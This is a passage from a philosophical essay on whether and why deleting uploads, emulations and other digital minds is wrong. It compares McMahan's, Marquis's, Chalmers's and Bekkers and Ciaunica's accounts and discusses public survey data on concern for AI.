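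Applying the sum to software goes beyond what McMahan says. He counts a psychological tie only when the earlier and later states belong to the same working brain tissue. He says that if a perfect replica replaced him, he might care about it for other reasons, but not in the way he cares about his own future. Taken literally, his view implies that an upload has no ties to its future, so its loss from being killed is zero. Using his sum for software requires replacing the brain-tissue condition with another, such as the continued running of the same program. Parfit's early view more readily allows ties in software, since he thought that sufficiently similar mental states could form a tie whatever connected them.

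Injuries whose effects come much later raise a serious objection. Suppose a saboteur plants a fault in the self-rewriting mind that will cause it agony in 20 years. After 20 halvings, the mind's tie to that time is less than a millionth of its full strength, so it has almost no interest now in avoiding the fault. Yet planting the fault is obviously terrible. McMahan met the same problem with a fetus injured before birth. The natural answer, which seems right for pain, is to count the interests the victim will have later. In 20 years the mind will badly want the agony to stop, whereas a mind killed earlier would never have that interest.

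McMahan came to think the answer fails for injuries that change the whole course of a life. He imagines a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida. The daughter grows up to have a partner, a job and friends she would never otherwise have had, and she may reasonably not regret the life she got. The injury then frustrates few of the interests she actually has. McMahan still thinks the mother acted wrongly, but he has to explain why in much the same way as he would explain why it is wrong to have a less fortunate child instead of a different, more fortunate one. He concedes that most people think causing the injury is worse than making that choice.

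A review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes him for leaving the idea of self-interested concern at an intuitive level. This matters for the self-rewriting mind, which might care passionately about what it will become. McMahan would have to say that this concern is more like a parent's for a child than a person's for herself, and the reviewer finds no independent test to separate the two.

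### Minds with a deletion date

Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of digital mind for which both calculations are hard to apply. An operator can delete such a mind and immediately start a newer, more productive one on the same hardware. Economic pressure could therefore lead to huge numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could live for a very long time, but live only briefly because nobody pays to run them longer.

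Suppose such a mind could run for 40 good years. A company starts it on Monday morning to do a week's accounts and plans to delete it on Friday night, but a technician deletes it on Monday night.

Being new does not reduce what a mind loses by being killed. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019), a blog post, imagines a man who seems to be 40 but came into existence fully formed a year ago. His death is as bad for him as any other 40-year-old's, because he loses just as good a future and has equally strong ties to it. Adding up a person's interest in living at every moment of his past would imply, absurdly, that this man loses less because his history is shorter. The post suggests counting only the strongest interest in living that a person ever has. Marquis also thinks the victim's past is irrelevant, since killing a patient waking from a coma is wrong because of the life ahead of him.

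The size of the loss depends much more on what we compare the death with. The mind loses four days if it would otherwise have lasted until Friday, and 40 years if the company would otherwise have left it running. Compared with never having existed, it has gained a day. *Death and the Value of Life* (McMahan 1988) discusses the general problem of choosing a comparison, which arises whenever something else would have killed the victim anyway.

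McMahan returns to such comparisons in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, a reply to the philosopher Tim Campbell. He considers Alex, who could die just after he begins to exist, at 30 or at 70. Dying at 30 gives Alex 30 more years than dying immediately, but 40 fewer than living until 70. McMahan adds that these years differ in weight as well as in number. When Alex has only just begun to exist, he has no ties to his future, so saving him is like creating somebody new. At 30 his ties are strong, and the reason to give him 40 more years is stronger than the reason to give 80 years to a being with no such ties. A mature digital mind has strong ties to its future from the start, as Alex does at 30, so there is no early stage at which deleting it would harm it only slightly.

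The right comparison seems to depend on whose choice one is judging. If the technician can't prevent the deletion scheduled for Friday, then he deprives the mind of four days by deleting it on Monday. The company can't use the Friday deadline to reduce its own responsibility, because it set that deadline. Otherwise, any murderer could make his crime less serious by arranging for a second murderer to kill the victim later if he didn't. Nor can the company defend itself by saying that it would never have made the mind without a deletion date, so the mind has gained a week of life. Parents who had a child only to sell its organs at the age of ten could also say that they had given it ten years of life, and nobody would accept that as a defence.

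Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, beyond not being deleted, such minds could have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. This would follow if dying young is a large deprivation for a being able to live long, or is very unfair when others live out long lives. They also warn that digital minds could multiply so fast that no budget could meet these claims. That seems to be a reason not to start minds that nobody can afford to keep running, but not a good reason to delete them afterwards.

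### The wish to go on

The upload has told the brother that it would like to go on. Another explanation is that killing is wrong because it frustrates this wish. Killing someone who wants to live frustrates a very strong desire. It also frustrates most of her other desires, because she has to be alive to finish her novel or visit her brother. A being that can't want to go on living has no such desire to frustrate. Peter Singer defended a view of this kind in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Michael Tooley, as Marquis reports, held that a being has a right to life only if it can desire its own continued existence. McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (1992) considers the bolder suggestion that frustrated desire fully explains why death is bad.

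The obvious counterexamples are people who are asleep, tired of life or suicidal. Killing them is wrong even if they don't want to live at that moment. Defenders can handle most of these cases. A sleeping woman still wants to live, just as she still believes Paris is in France. Tooley also allowed for people who have been drugged or indoctrinated.

Marquis's deeper objection, which is harder to answer, is that we want to live because life contains good things. If life were good only because we wanted it, a dying woman could make her death harmless by getting rid of her desire to live, which he thinks is absurd. An upload's operator might actually be able to remove that desire, by editing the file until the upload no longer minded being wiped, before wiping it.

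A defender could say that the editing was wrong and that the upload's earlier wish still counts. That answer doesn't cover a mind that engineers built from the start not to care. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related worry about designing new minds to have preferences that guarantee they consent to their treatment. A mind might enjoy every day and still not care whether it is deleted tonight. If only desire matters, deleting it does it no harm. It seems more plausible that it loses something, since its enjoyment is as real as anyone's and would have continued.

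The upload's desire to live may still matter, since ignoring its request to go on living seems to be a further wrong beyond the loss of its good years. Marquis can accept this, because a desire to live and a valuable future can each be sufficient to make killing wrong.

### Respect for persons

McMahan considers a man who can't live for more than another day and will spend it in bed. Killing him painlessly would frustrate at most a very weak interest, but it still seems seriously wrong. McMahan thinks this is because the killer fails to respect the man as an autonomous person, whose nature and capacities give him rights.

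His full theory therefore has two tiers. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, the wrongness of killing a being below the level of a person depends on the strength of its interest in living, while killing a person is equally wrong whether the victim is young or old, gifted or ungifted. The upper tier resembles Immanuel Kant's view that rational beings are ends in themselves. On this view, a being that can reason and set its own aims has a worth that doesn't vary with how much good it has ahead of it. Killing it for one's own purposes treats it as a thing to be used, and so wrongs it however little time it had left.

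If this is right, a mind that is a person on Monday night has full protection, even if the company will delete it on Friday. The fast upload, with 10,000 years ahead, counts the same as the woman with 40 years left, unless greater capacities bring a higher moral status.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller (2012), in *What makes killing wrong?*, deny that respect adds anything to an explanation based on harm. In their example, Abe robs Betty and shoots her in the head so that she can't testify against him. They say the shooting is disrespectful because it takes away Betty's autonomy, and that losing autonomy is a kind of harm.

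One reply is that the same loss can occur without the disrespect. A surgeon who kills Betty by an honest mistake takes away just as much autonomy as Abe does, but doesn't treat her as an obstacle. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller would say that Abe's intention is bad only because he intends a harm. They are probably right about that, but the wrong could still be larger than the harm. The man with one day left is the harder case for their view, at least if the size of a harm depends on how long it would have lasted.

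A worse problem for the respect view is that it gives much less protection to beings that can't reason or set aims, including newborn babies. McMahan accepts, unhappily, that his theory would permit killing an infant if other interests were strong enough. An upload damaged in the scan, so that it could feel but no longer reason, might also lose most of its protection. How well such an upload was protected would then depend largely on a test of reasoning, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

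### Everything the victim could do

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller argue that killing is wrong because it causes total disability, the irreversible loss of all abilities. In their example, Abe shoots Betty, which causes her death but also leaves her unable to do anything ever again.

To separate the two effects, they change the story so that Betty survives. Colours and shapes drift through her mind at random, but she can't control her body, her thoughts or her experiences, and she feels neither pleasure nor pain. They think she is no better off than if she had died. If so, death is no worse than total disability, and the loss of abilities explains all that was wrong with shooting her. A single rule against disabling can then replace separate rules against killing and disabling.

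They use the argument to defend organ transplants from patients who have lost every ability but whose bodies are still alive. The argument also has an odd result for the upload on the server. On this view, if the technician leaves the upload running but removes all its control over what it says and thinks, this is as bad as wiping it. If he later wipes what is left, he does the upload no further wrong, as long as it felt no pleasure and had left no instructions against it. A temporary shutdown is different because the loss of abilities is reversible, as under anaesthesia.

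The main objection to this explanation is that it may value people unequally. If killing is wrong because of the abilities lost, it might be worse to kill a talented person than an untalented one, and worse still to kill an enhanced mind that can follow a thousand conversations at once. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller list several replies without choosing one. They could say that everyone whose abilities pass a minimal threshold has equal value, that justice requires equal treatment whatever people's abilities are, or that some killings really are worse than others. They add, fairly, that rival explanations have the same problem. If killing is wrong because it shortens life, killing the young is worse than killing the old.

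Their treatment of pleasure raises a different doubt. They concede that pleasant experience may be valuable even without any ability, so it could be wrong to kill a totally disabled Betty who was enjoying herself. But then death can take away something besides abilities. They are probably right that a separate rule against killing wouldn't help us weigh pleasure against ability, but their concession brings back part of Marquis's account.

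### A mouse that enjoys itself and a planner that feels nothing

Suppose an emulated mouse enjoys food and warmth, has no wishes about its future, and has two good years left. If we simply add up the good it would have had, killing it deprives it of the equivalent of two good human years, or less if a mouse's year contains less good than a human's. McMahan discounts that loss by the strength of the mouse's psychological connection to its future self, so if the connection is one-tenth throughout, the loss is 0.2 years. The view that killing is wrong because it frustrates desires about the future gives no objection to killing the mouse painlessly, and Singer argued that such a being might be replaceable by another equally happy one. An operator who held that view could see nothing wrong with deleting one mouse each evening and starting another each morning.

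The respect view doesn't protect the mouse either. Kant thought that we have no direct duties to animals, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it hardens people towards one another. Marquis replies that we have no reason to expect such hardening unless the animals' suffering already matters in itself. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller give the mouse some protection, since it can run about and choose what to eat. If their minimal threshold lay just above plants and applied to every being, not only to persons, the mouse would count as much as a human, a result they presumably don't want.

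A mouse loses something when it dies, even if the loss is small. This is good evidence that neither the wish to live nor respect for reason fully explains why killing is wrong.

A program might reason, keep its promises and make plans for next year without having any experiences. Many philosophers would say that such a program has no moral status. They argue that we can wrong a being only if things can go well or badly for it, and that this requires experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, erasing the program may break a contract or waste a useful tool, but it can't wrong the program.

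Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reject this conclusion in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted someone as a full and equal member of society if she had two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so the planner could in principle be a person with valid claims of its own. They don't think that today's AI systems have these powers, or that future systems will acquire them unless somebody designs them in.

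They expect the objection that what matters most is whether the planner can suffer. They answer that treating humans as merely sentient would be grossly inadequate. In their view, we owe people more than pleasant feelings, and what sets humans apart is their ability to reason and to pursue their own vision of the good, not something they share with shrimp. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only sentience matters, but it doesn't show that reasoning matters without sentience, since reasoning may deserve respect only in a being that also feels.

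In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have serious goals but feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. If he is right, a being can matter without good or bad feelings. But his Vulcans still have experiences, so the example doesn't show that a being without any, like the planner, can matter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mean their argument to cover even a being of that kind.

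They see four possible responses to such a planner:

- add sentience to Rawls's requirements
- give up his idea of the person
- treat the planner as a person on the same terms as a human
- accept it as a person but rethink what persons owe one another

They tentatively prefer the last. They argue that adding sentience would make political membership depend on a disputed theory of the mind, which Rawls wanted to avoid. This is a strong argument about what a liberal state may do, but it has less force for the technician, who isn't setting a state's rules and may have to act on his own view of what matters.

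Their preferred response also doesn't settle whether deleting the planner would be as bad as killing a human, even if the planner is a person. They think that artificial persons would differ from humans in what it takes to continue existing, which would make identical treatment hard to justify.

They also say that the two powers require persistence, because a person exercises them over a whole life. A program that ran for only a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. If an early deadline could stop a mind from being a person, however, the company could remove protection from the mind with a deletion date just by setting that date early enough. It would be better to consider how long the mind is able to live and plan, rather than how long its owner intends to let it.

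The table below gives losses in good years unless otherwise noted. It assumes that every mind except the planner has experiences and that a running program can fill the role McMahan gives to brain tissue.

| Mind | Lost future | Time-relative interests | Wish to live | Respect for persons | Lost abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with 40 good years left | 40 | 40 with full ties; about 28 if they weaken by 2% a year | Protected if she wants to live | Fully protected | Protected |
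| Upload at 1,000 times human speed, 10 calendar years left | 10,000 | 10,000 with full ties; about 50 if they weaken by 2% per subjective year | Protected if it wants to go on | Same as the woman, if it is a person | Protected |
| Mind whose tie to its future halves each year | All its remaining good years | At most 2 | Protected if it wants to go on | Fully protected if it is a person | Protected |
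| New, mature mind deleted on Monday instead of Friday | 4 days or 40 years, depending on the comparison | About the same if its ties are strong | Protected if it wants to go on | Fully protected if it is a person, whatever the deadline | Protected |
| Emulated mouse with 2 good years left | At most 2 | 0.2 with a tie of one-tenth | Not protected from painless killing | Not protected | Some protection |
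| Planner that feels nothing | Unclear: it has projects but no enjoyment | 0 if only experienced goods count | Protected if a wish need not be felt | Protected if reasoning is enough | Protected if abilities matter without experience |

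## Whether an upload has the same protection as the person copied

All five explanations of why killing is wrong would have protected the woman while she was alive and well. Her brother could argue from there to the upload:

1. It is wrong to kill a human person.
2. A faithful upload has the same functions and the same experiences as the human it copies.
3. If two minds differ only in their material and their origin, they have the same moral status.
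4. So it is wrong to kill a faithful upload.

Philosophers dispute whether an upload is the same person as the original, but a man who wants his sister's upload protected doesn't have to prove that it is her. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin is a different person, and Chalmers would die if someone killed him and left the twin alive. But killing the twin would also be murder. The upload could likewise be a new individual and still have all the protection that the sister had.

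### What has to be the same

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the claim about material and origin with two principles. Both apply to two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, the two have the same moral status if they differ only in their substrate, the material their minds run on. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

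Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting the substrate principle to racism, because they think whether a mind is made of silicon or carbon matters as little in itself as skin colour. On origin, they point out that people already accept many deliberate choices in how children are made. A child conceived through IVF has the same moral status as any other, and even most opponents of human cloning accept that a cloned baby would too.

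Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that a being's material or origin matters if it affects what the being can do or feel. If some procedure made a fetus develop without a brain, the child's status would differ from other children's because it had no mind, but it would be the same as that of a child who lacked a brain from natural causes. So someone who is sure that only living tissue can feel anything can accept both principles and still tell the technician to go ahead.

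"Functionality" could mean outward behaviour, which a simulation can match, or inner workings, which only an emulation reproduces. Chalmers means inner workings when he describes a computer that is a "functional isomorph" of a brain. Such a computer has an element for every neuron, and for anything else that matters to how the brain works, and each element gives the same outputs as its counterpart for the same inputs.

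"The same conscious experience" presumably means that the upload would feel what the woman would have felt in the same situation. It can't mean the same experiences at every moment, because the upload is on a server and she would have been in her kitchen.

Taken literally, the two principles would cover almost no upload. The woman could walk, and her upload can't unless someone gives it a robot body. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would also find a phone call far slower than she did. But no two humans have the same functionality and experience either. A concert pianist and a man who was born deaf differ in both, and killing either is equally wrong. The two principles can't explain that equality, so it must come from something more like a threshold. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give one when they add that a sentient AI would have full moral status if its sapience were similar to a normal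 adult's. The upload could meet that threshold without matching the woman exactly.

Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give the example of giving a life-saving treatment to a younger patient rather than an older one because she will benefit more. They also suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage others from making them. And a parent owes her own child more than she owes a stranger's, so the company that made the upload may owe it more than the technician does. None of this clearly permits the erasure, just as a doctor who gives the last dose to the younger patient isn't allowed to kill the older one.

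### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The claim that a faithful upload has the same experiences is harder to defend, since nobody can look inside the server and see whether it feels anything. Chalmers considers a slower kind of uploading. Suppose that, while the woman is alive and awake, a tiny device attaches to one of her neurons and records how it behaves. The device then replaces the neuron, sending neighbouring cells exactly the signals it would have sent. Other devices replace the rest of her neurons one by one, perhaps over months, until a computer does all the work of her brain.

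Her behaviour never changes, because each device passes on the same signals as the cell it replaced. If she said at the start that she was conscious, she will still say so at the end. Chalmers considers what could have happened to her experience as her cells were replaced.

Her experience could have vanished all at once, when a device replaced one particular part. Chalmers suggests splitting that part into ten or more smaller ones and replacing those in turn. Either her experience now fades over several steps, or replacing one of the smaller parts ends it at once, and we split that part as well. If it never fades, then replacing a single neuron, or something smaller, would turn a full mental life into nothing, which is very hard to believe.

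Her experience could instead have faded gradually. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white yet sincerely praise the red of a sunset. She would reason as well as ever but be badly wrong about what she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too. He concludes that her experience most likely stayed the same throughout, and that the computer at the end is conscious.

The brother needs slightly more than this, because an upload could be conscious but feel things differently from his sister. Chalmers answers with an argument he published in 1996. Suppose the part of her brain that handles colour made a tomato look red to her, while a silicon duplicate of that part made it look blue. A surgeon could install the duplicate beside the original, with a switch between them. Whenever he flipped the switch, the tomato's colour would change for her, but she wouldn't notice, because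 both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain. This seems absurd, so Chalmers thinks the two circuits would produce the same experience.

In the original story, a company scanned the woman's brain after she died, rather than replacing it gradually. Chalmers doesn't think this difference matters. If experience depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, a scanned upload with the right organisation would have the same experiences as one made by replacing her brain neuron by neuron.

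Chalmers's argument has two weak points. He openly assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters, and the fly models, which give every neuron the same electrical constants, fall far short of this. He also assumes that a person who reasons well can't be so wrong about her own experience, but some patients are. People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet they insist that they can see, and they describe things that aren't there. Chalmers could fairly reply that brain damage explains their mistake, whereas the woman's brain processes information perfectly at every stage. But his argument would then depend on a judgement about which mistakes a healthy mind could make. Carrying out the replacement wouldn't test that judgement, because she would say the same things whether or not he was right.

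### The biological objection

John Searle was the best-known critic of the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering the Chinese symbols he receives with other Chinese symbols. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese.

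One reply was that the program should imitate the neurons of a real Chinese speaker, as an emulation would. Searle changed the story so that the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. The system still produces the right answers, and Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not whatever in the brain produces a mind.

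Searle also responded to neuron replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he described a patient who notices that she is going blind as chips replace her neurons. She tries to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. She isn't wrong about her experience, so Chalmers's objection to fading doesn't apply to her. But nothing in her head corresponds to the thought "I'm going blind", because her remaining neurons receive exactly the signals they would have received if she could see, and they respond in the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's own belief that brains cause thoughts.

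Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) give a recent version of the biological objection in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They imagine an AI that begs to be kept running and a baby born at 36 weeks who can't speak. Power will run out within a day and there is only one plug, so someone has to choose between them. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI, and they think this would harm nobody.

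Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that only living things can be subjects of experience, and that an AI isn't alive. A living thing constantly makes its own parts and in doing so keeps itself separate from its surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A server doesn't build its own chips, and nothing in its physical make-up works to keep the program going. If someone cuts the power, the hardware stops executing instructions, whereas a body whose metabolism stops begins to decay. Bekkers and Ciaunica therefore call mind uploading incoherent and put the probability that an AI is conscious at close to zero.

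They don't think consciousness requires carbon. On their view, a physical replica of a brain would be conscious if the replica were alive, and so would a self-producing system made from something else. But they think a computer model of a brain only describes it and would not be conscious, just as a perfect model of a storm makes nothing wet.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of. But other properties depend only on organisation, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. The storm example therefore doesn't show which kind of property consciousness is. Chalmers uses neuron replacement to argue that consciousness depends on organisation and so would survive simulation. He adds that nobody knows how neurons could produce experience either, so our ignorance about silicon is no special reason to rule it out. This puts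 silicon and neurons on a less equal footing than he suggests, since each of us knows that at least one brain is conscious but doesn't know this of any computer.

Bekkers and Ciaunica accept the possibility that Chalmers finds implausible. They predict that as chips replaced the woman's neurons, her thoughts would feel more and more mechanical or foreign to her, until only "a speaking automaton" was left. As partial evidence, they cite artificial limbs. One user described the experience as "fitting a dead thing to your live body", and 90 to 98 percent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb. But artificial limbs don't do everything real ones do, and users say these limbs feel strange. So these cases can't support the claim that experience would fade even if every function stayed the same and nobody reported a difference.

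Bekkers and Ciaunica say it would count against their view if a person's behaviour and self-reports stayed the same after silicon had replaced her whole brain. This is an odd test for them to choose. Self-reports are a kind of behaviour, and they expect behaviour to stay the same, so she would pass the test even if they were right.

A near-zero probability that an upload would be conscious seems far too confident, since Bekkers and Ciaunica concede that no experiment could decide between their picture of reality and the physicalist one they reject. Bostrom and Shulman go almost as far in the other direction, tentatively proposing that sufficiently accurate human brain emulations would be conscious. I think the replacement argument makes this more likely than not, but not certain.

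Some critics of uploading don't think consciousness requires life. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, and ordinary computers lack the right structure whatever software they run. If the theory is right, the same upload might be conscious on specially built chips but not on an ordinary server.

If the biological objection is right, the upload resembles the planner that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar might still count it as a person, but the brother could no longer argue that it has the same mind as his sister and therefore the same status.

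### Relationships and near misses

The claim about material and origin also has possible exceptions. Bostrom and Shulman mention two, from the philosophers Mary Anne Warren and Shelly Kagan.

Warren holds that certain mental capacities are enough to give a being moral status, but that relationships can raise the status of a being whose capacities alone would give it a lower one. On this view, pets and human babies gain status from their relationships with the people they live with. If nobody cares about an emulated baby, a human baby with exactly the same mind and devoted parents could therefore have a higher status.

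The emulated baby has a lower status because nobody cares about it, and its status would rise if someone adopted it. A faithful upload of an adult doesn't depend on anyone caring about it, since its own capacities already qualify it for as much protection as the woman who was copied had. If it did depend on that, an upload with a loving brother would have more protection than an identical one whose relatives had all died, which would be a bad result.

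Kagan's exception concerns what a being might easily have been, as opposed to what it could still become. He holds that a human with a severe cognitive disability has a higher status than an animal with similar mental abilities, because the process that produced the human, unlike the one that produced the animal, could easily have produced someone with typical human abilities.

Suppose a fault during the scan left an upload with roughly the mind of a mouse, but a slightly better scan would have produced a person. An emulated mouse with the same abilities was never close to being a person. Kagan's view seems to give the damaged upload a higher status, although the two minds have the same functions and experiences and differ only in their history. If the damaged upload does have a higher status, the ontogeny principle is false.

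Kagan's idea is much harder to apply to software than to people. A disabled man would have been the same human being if his brain had developed typically. But the server that now runs payroll software would have been running the woman's upload if the technician had loaded a different file, and nobody thinks this gives the payroll software any moral status. To use the exception, we would have to know whether a better scan would have produced the same upload in better condition or a different upload.

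Both exceptions can raise the status of a limited mind, but neither gives the technician a reason to treat a faithful upload as less than a person.

### Uploads with something missing

Actual uploads will probably differ from their originals in some way, and the two principles don't apply to minds that differ. If identical minds have the same status, it doesn't follow that different minds have different statuses. The brother can still use the principles indirectly, by looking for another human whose mind matches the upload better than his sister's does.

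The principles work well for an upload that has lost half its memories. Some people lose years of memories through injury or illness, and killing them is still murder. If the upload has a mind like that of a person with the same gaps, and the same kind of experience, the principles give it that person's status. The missing memories also needn't reduce what it would lose by dying. In McMahan's terms, it can have strong psychological connections to itself a year from now while remembering nothing of its childhood.

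It matters which half is missing, though. The upload could lose its memories of every holiday and birthday and still be able to talk, plan and recognise its brother. If it lost the meanings of half its words and the second step of every skill, it might not be able to think at all. Its closest human match would then be someone with severe brain damage, whose moral status is disputed.

An upload without emotion is harder to match, because there may be no human whose mind is quite like it. Suppose the scan captured the woman's wiring but missed the chemical signalling behind her moods, much as the fly model leaves out neuromodulation. The upload can see, remember and argue, but nothing feels good or bad to it. Some brain injuries flatten a patient's emotions, but these patients can usually still enjoy a meal or feel the pain of a burn.

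The principles therefore don't settle the upload's status, which depends on what gives a being status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sentience broadly, as the capacity for any conscious experience, so the upload could still meet their threshold for full status. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter would give it none. Chalmers's Vulcans are a closer comparison than any human patient. If it is wrong to kill a Vulcan for a trivial reason, three months' unpaid rent doesn't seem a good enough reason to wipe this upload.

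Removing emotion could also damage the upload's reasoning. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with injuries to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion and made disastrous decisions. The upload might be able to list the reasons for and against moving to another server but be unable to choose. Anyone who bases its protection on its ability to reason would have to find out how much of that ability was left.

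The principles help least with a program that behaves exactly like the woman but computes its behaviour in a different way. Such a program could look up each answer in an enormous table that lists every conversation she could have and what she would say next, then read it out. It would pass any test the brother could give it over the phone, including questions about memories she never wrote down.

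If functionality means outward behaviour, the program has the same functionality as the woman. But the principles also require the same experience, and Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think the table has any. He imagines replacing the brain in tiny steps that preserve its organisation. Replacing the whole brain with a table at once destroys that organisation, so it wouldn't be strange if experience vanished too.

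Real programs are likely to fall between the table and a faithful emulation. To save money, the operator might replace a thousand simulated neurons with one small program that predicts their combined output, and later do the same with a million. The upload would sound the same on the phone after each change. Bostrom and Shulman think that some systems built very differently from brains could be conscious, so the simplified version might be too. But the brother couldn't infer this from the original upload's consciousness, and he couldn't tell that anything had changed without seeing the code.

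### What the public thinks

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, questioned 1,169 US adults in April and May for the 2023 wave of its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023). It balanced the results to match the census. Respondents rated their moral concern for various kinds of AI, including cleaning robots, language algorithms and "exact digital copies of human brains".

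The brain copies received the most concern. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports an average of 3.43 for them on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 2021 wave they averaged 3.33, while video game characters averaged 2.46. The small rise may be noise, since Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of their 93 comparisons between the two waves.

The average of 3.43 is only a little above the middle of the scale, even though the question described the copies as exact. It measures concern, not beliefs about killing, and someone can feel some concern for a mouse and still kill it. The respondents may also have disagreed about whether such a copy would feel anything, in which case the average combines their factual views with their moral ones.

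The same people rated how socially connected various AIs were to humans, and brain copies did not differ significantly from language algorithms, personal assistants or video game characters. If Warren is right that relationships can raise a being's status, the damaged uploads that most need that help may not get it.

The latest wave dates from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. Average moral concern across the kinds of AI was 2.94 in the representative sample and 2.51 among the Prolific users, who were more educated and had more experience with AI. Differences in demographics and experience explained only about 4 percent of that gap. Many studies of attitudes to digital minds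 recruit through Prolific, so they may underestimate the public's concern.

In the representative sample, 35 percent thought that sentient AI was possible, 25 percent thought it was not, and 40 percent weren't sure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing it. Wanting nobody to make such minds is consistent with caring about them, but a ban wouldn't settle what the technician should do with an upload that already exists.

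In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues studied a different question, whether people approve of uploading itself. They asked participants to judge a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, condemned him more. Science fiction fans and people who were anxious about death were more approving. These traits have little to do with whether an upload has experiences. Someone could also condemn the scientist for uploading himself and still think it wrong to erase the upload, just as someone who opposes human cloning can think it wrong to kill a clone.

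## Whether enhanced minds would have more protection than humans

A faithful upload is protected because its mind matches a human's, but that argument doesn't cover a mind unlike any human's. Suppose the man whose implants let him follow a thousand conversations at once also gains another 400 good years from them, while his unenhanced neighbour has 40 left. Nobody in this debate thinks the implants make it acceptable to kill him, but people disagree about whether killing him would be worse than killing his neighbour.

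Killing an enhanced mind might be worse than killing a human because the enhanced mind has more to lose, or because it has a higher moral status, so that even an equal loss would count for more. Shulman and Bostrom have a term for each possibility. A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and will usually have more to lose by dying. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human.

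To tell the two apart, suppose the man and his neighbour have equally painful headaches and there is one aspirin. If the man is only a super-beneficiary, his headache matters no more than his neighbour's, because a talent for enjoying life doesn't make this pain worse. If he is a super-patient, his headache matters more, and he should get the aspirin.

Super-beneficiaries are fairly plausible. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of life instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that engineers could make pleasures far stronger than ours. Natural selection would favor animals that feel more pain from a burn than pleasure from a meal, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters that much. A designed mind needn't have this imbalance. The possibility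 of super-patients is much more controversial.

### The case for a ceiling

Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) argued against moral statuses higher than a human's. On his view, a being is a person if it can act on reasons, or can hold others to account and answer to them in turn. In this debate, "person" covers every being that passes that threshold, whether or not some have a higher status. Buchanan held that exceeding the threshold by more does not raise a being's status. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012) contrasts this with wealth. A millionaire who earns another pound is richer, but on Buchanan's view a person who learns to reason better is not more of a person.

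This fits how people already think about one another. A judge may reason far better than the man she sentences, but murdering her would be no worse than murdering him. Buchanan infers that greater powers of reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status. He admits that he may only be failing to imagine such a being. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), his reply to the philosopher David DeGrazia, he still doubted that anyone had shown such beings to be possible.

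The capacity to respond to reasons is a sensible threshold because it greatly changes how we should treat a being. We have to argue with a being that has this capacity, rather than lead it away as we might a sheep, and we can blame it for what it does. It is hard to think of a similarly important change that would come from responding to reasons even better.

### Why the scale might continue

A mouse has some moral status and a human has more, apparently because their minds differ. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that humans need not have the highest possible status. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, Kagan multiplies the importance of an interest by the status of the being that has it, and status depends partly on psychological capacities. A being's capacities could exceed the human level, so its status could too.

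Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a suspicious coincidence if human minds happened to be the best size for moral status. This is a good objection to the view that moral status peaks at the human level, but Buchanan defends a threshold, which any number of larger minds could also pass. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people have the same status as anybody else. This gives Buchanan some support, because it means extra capacity doesn't raise status unless it is the right kind.

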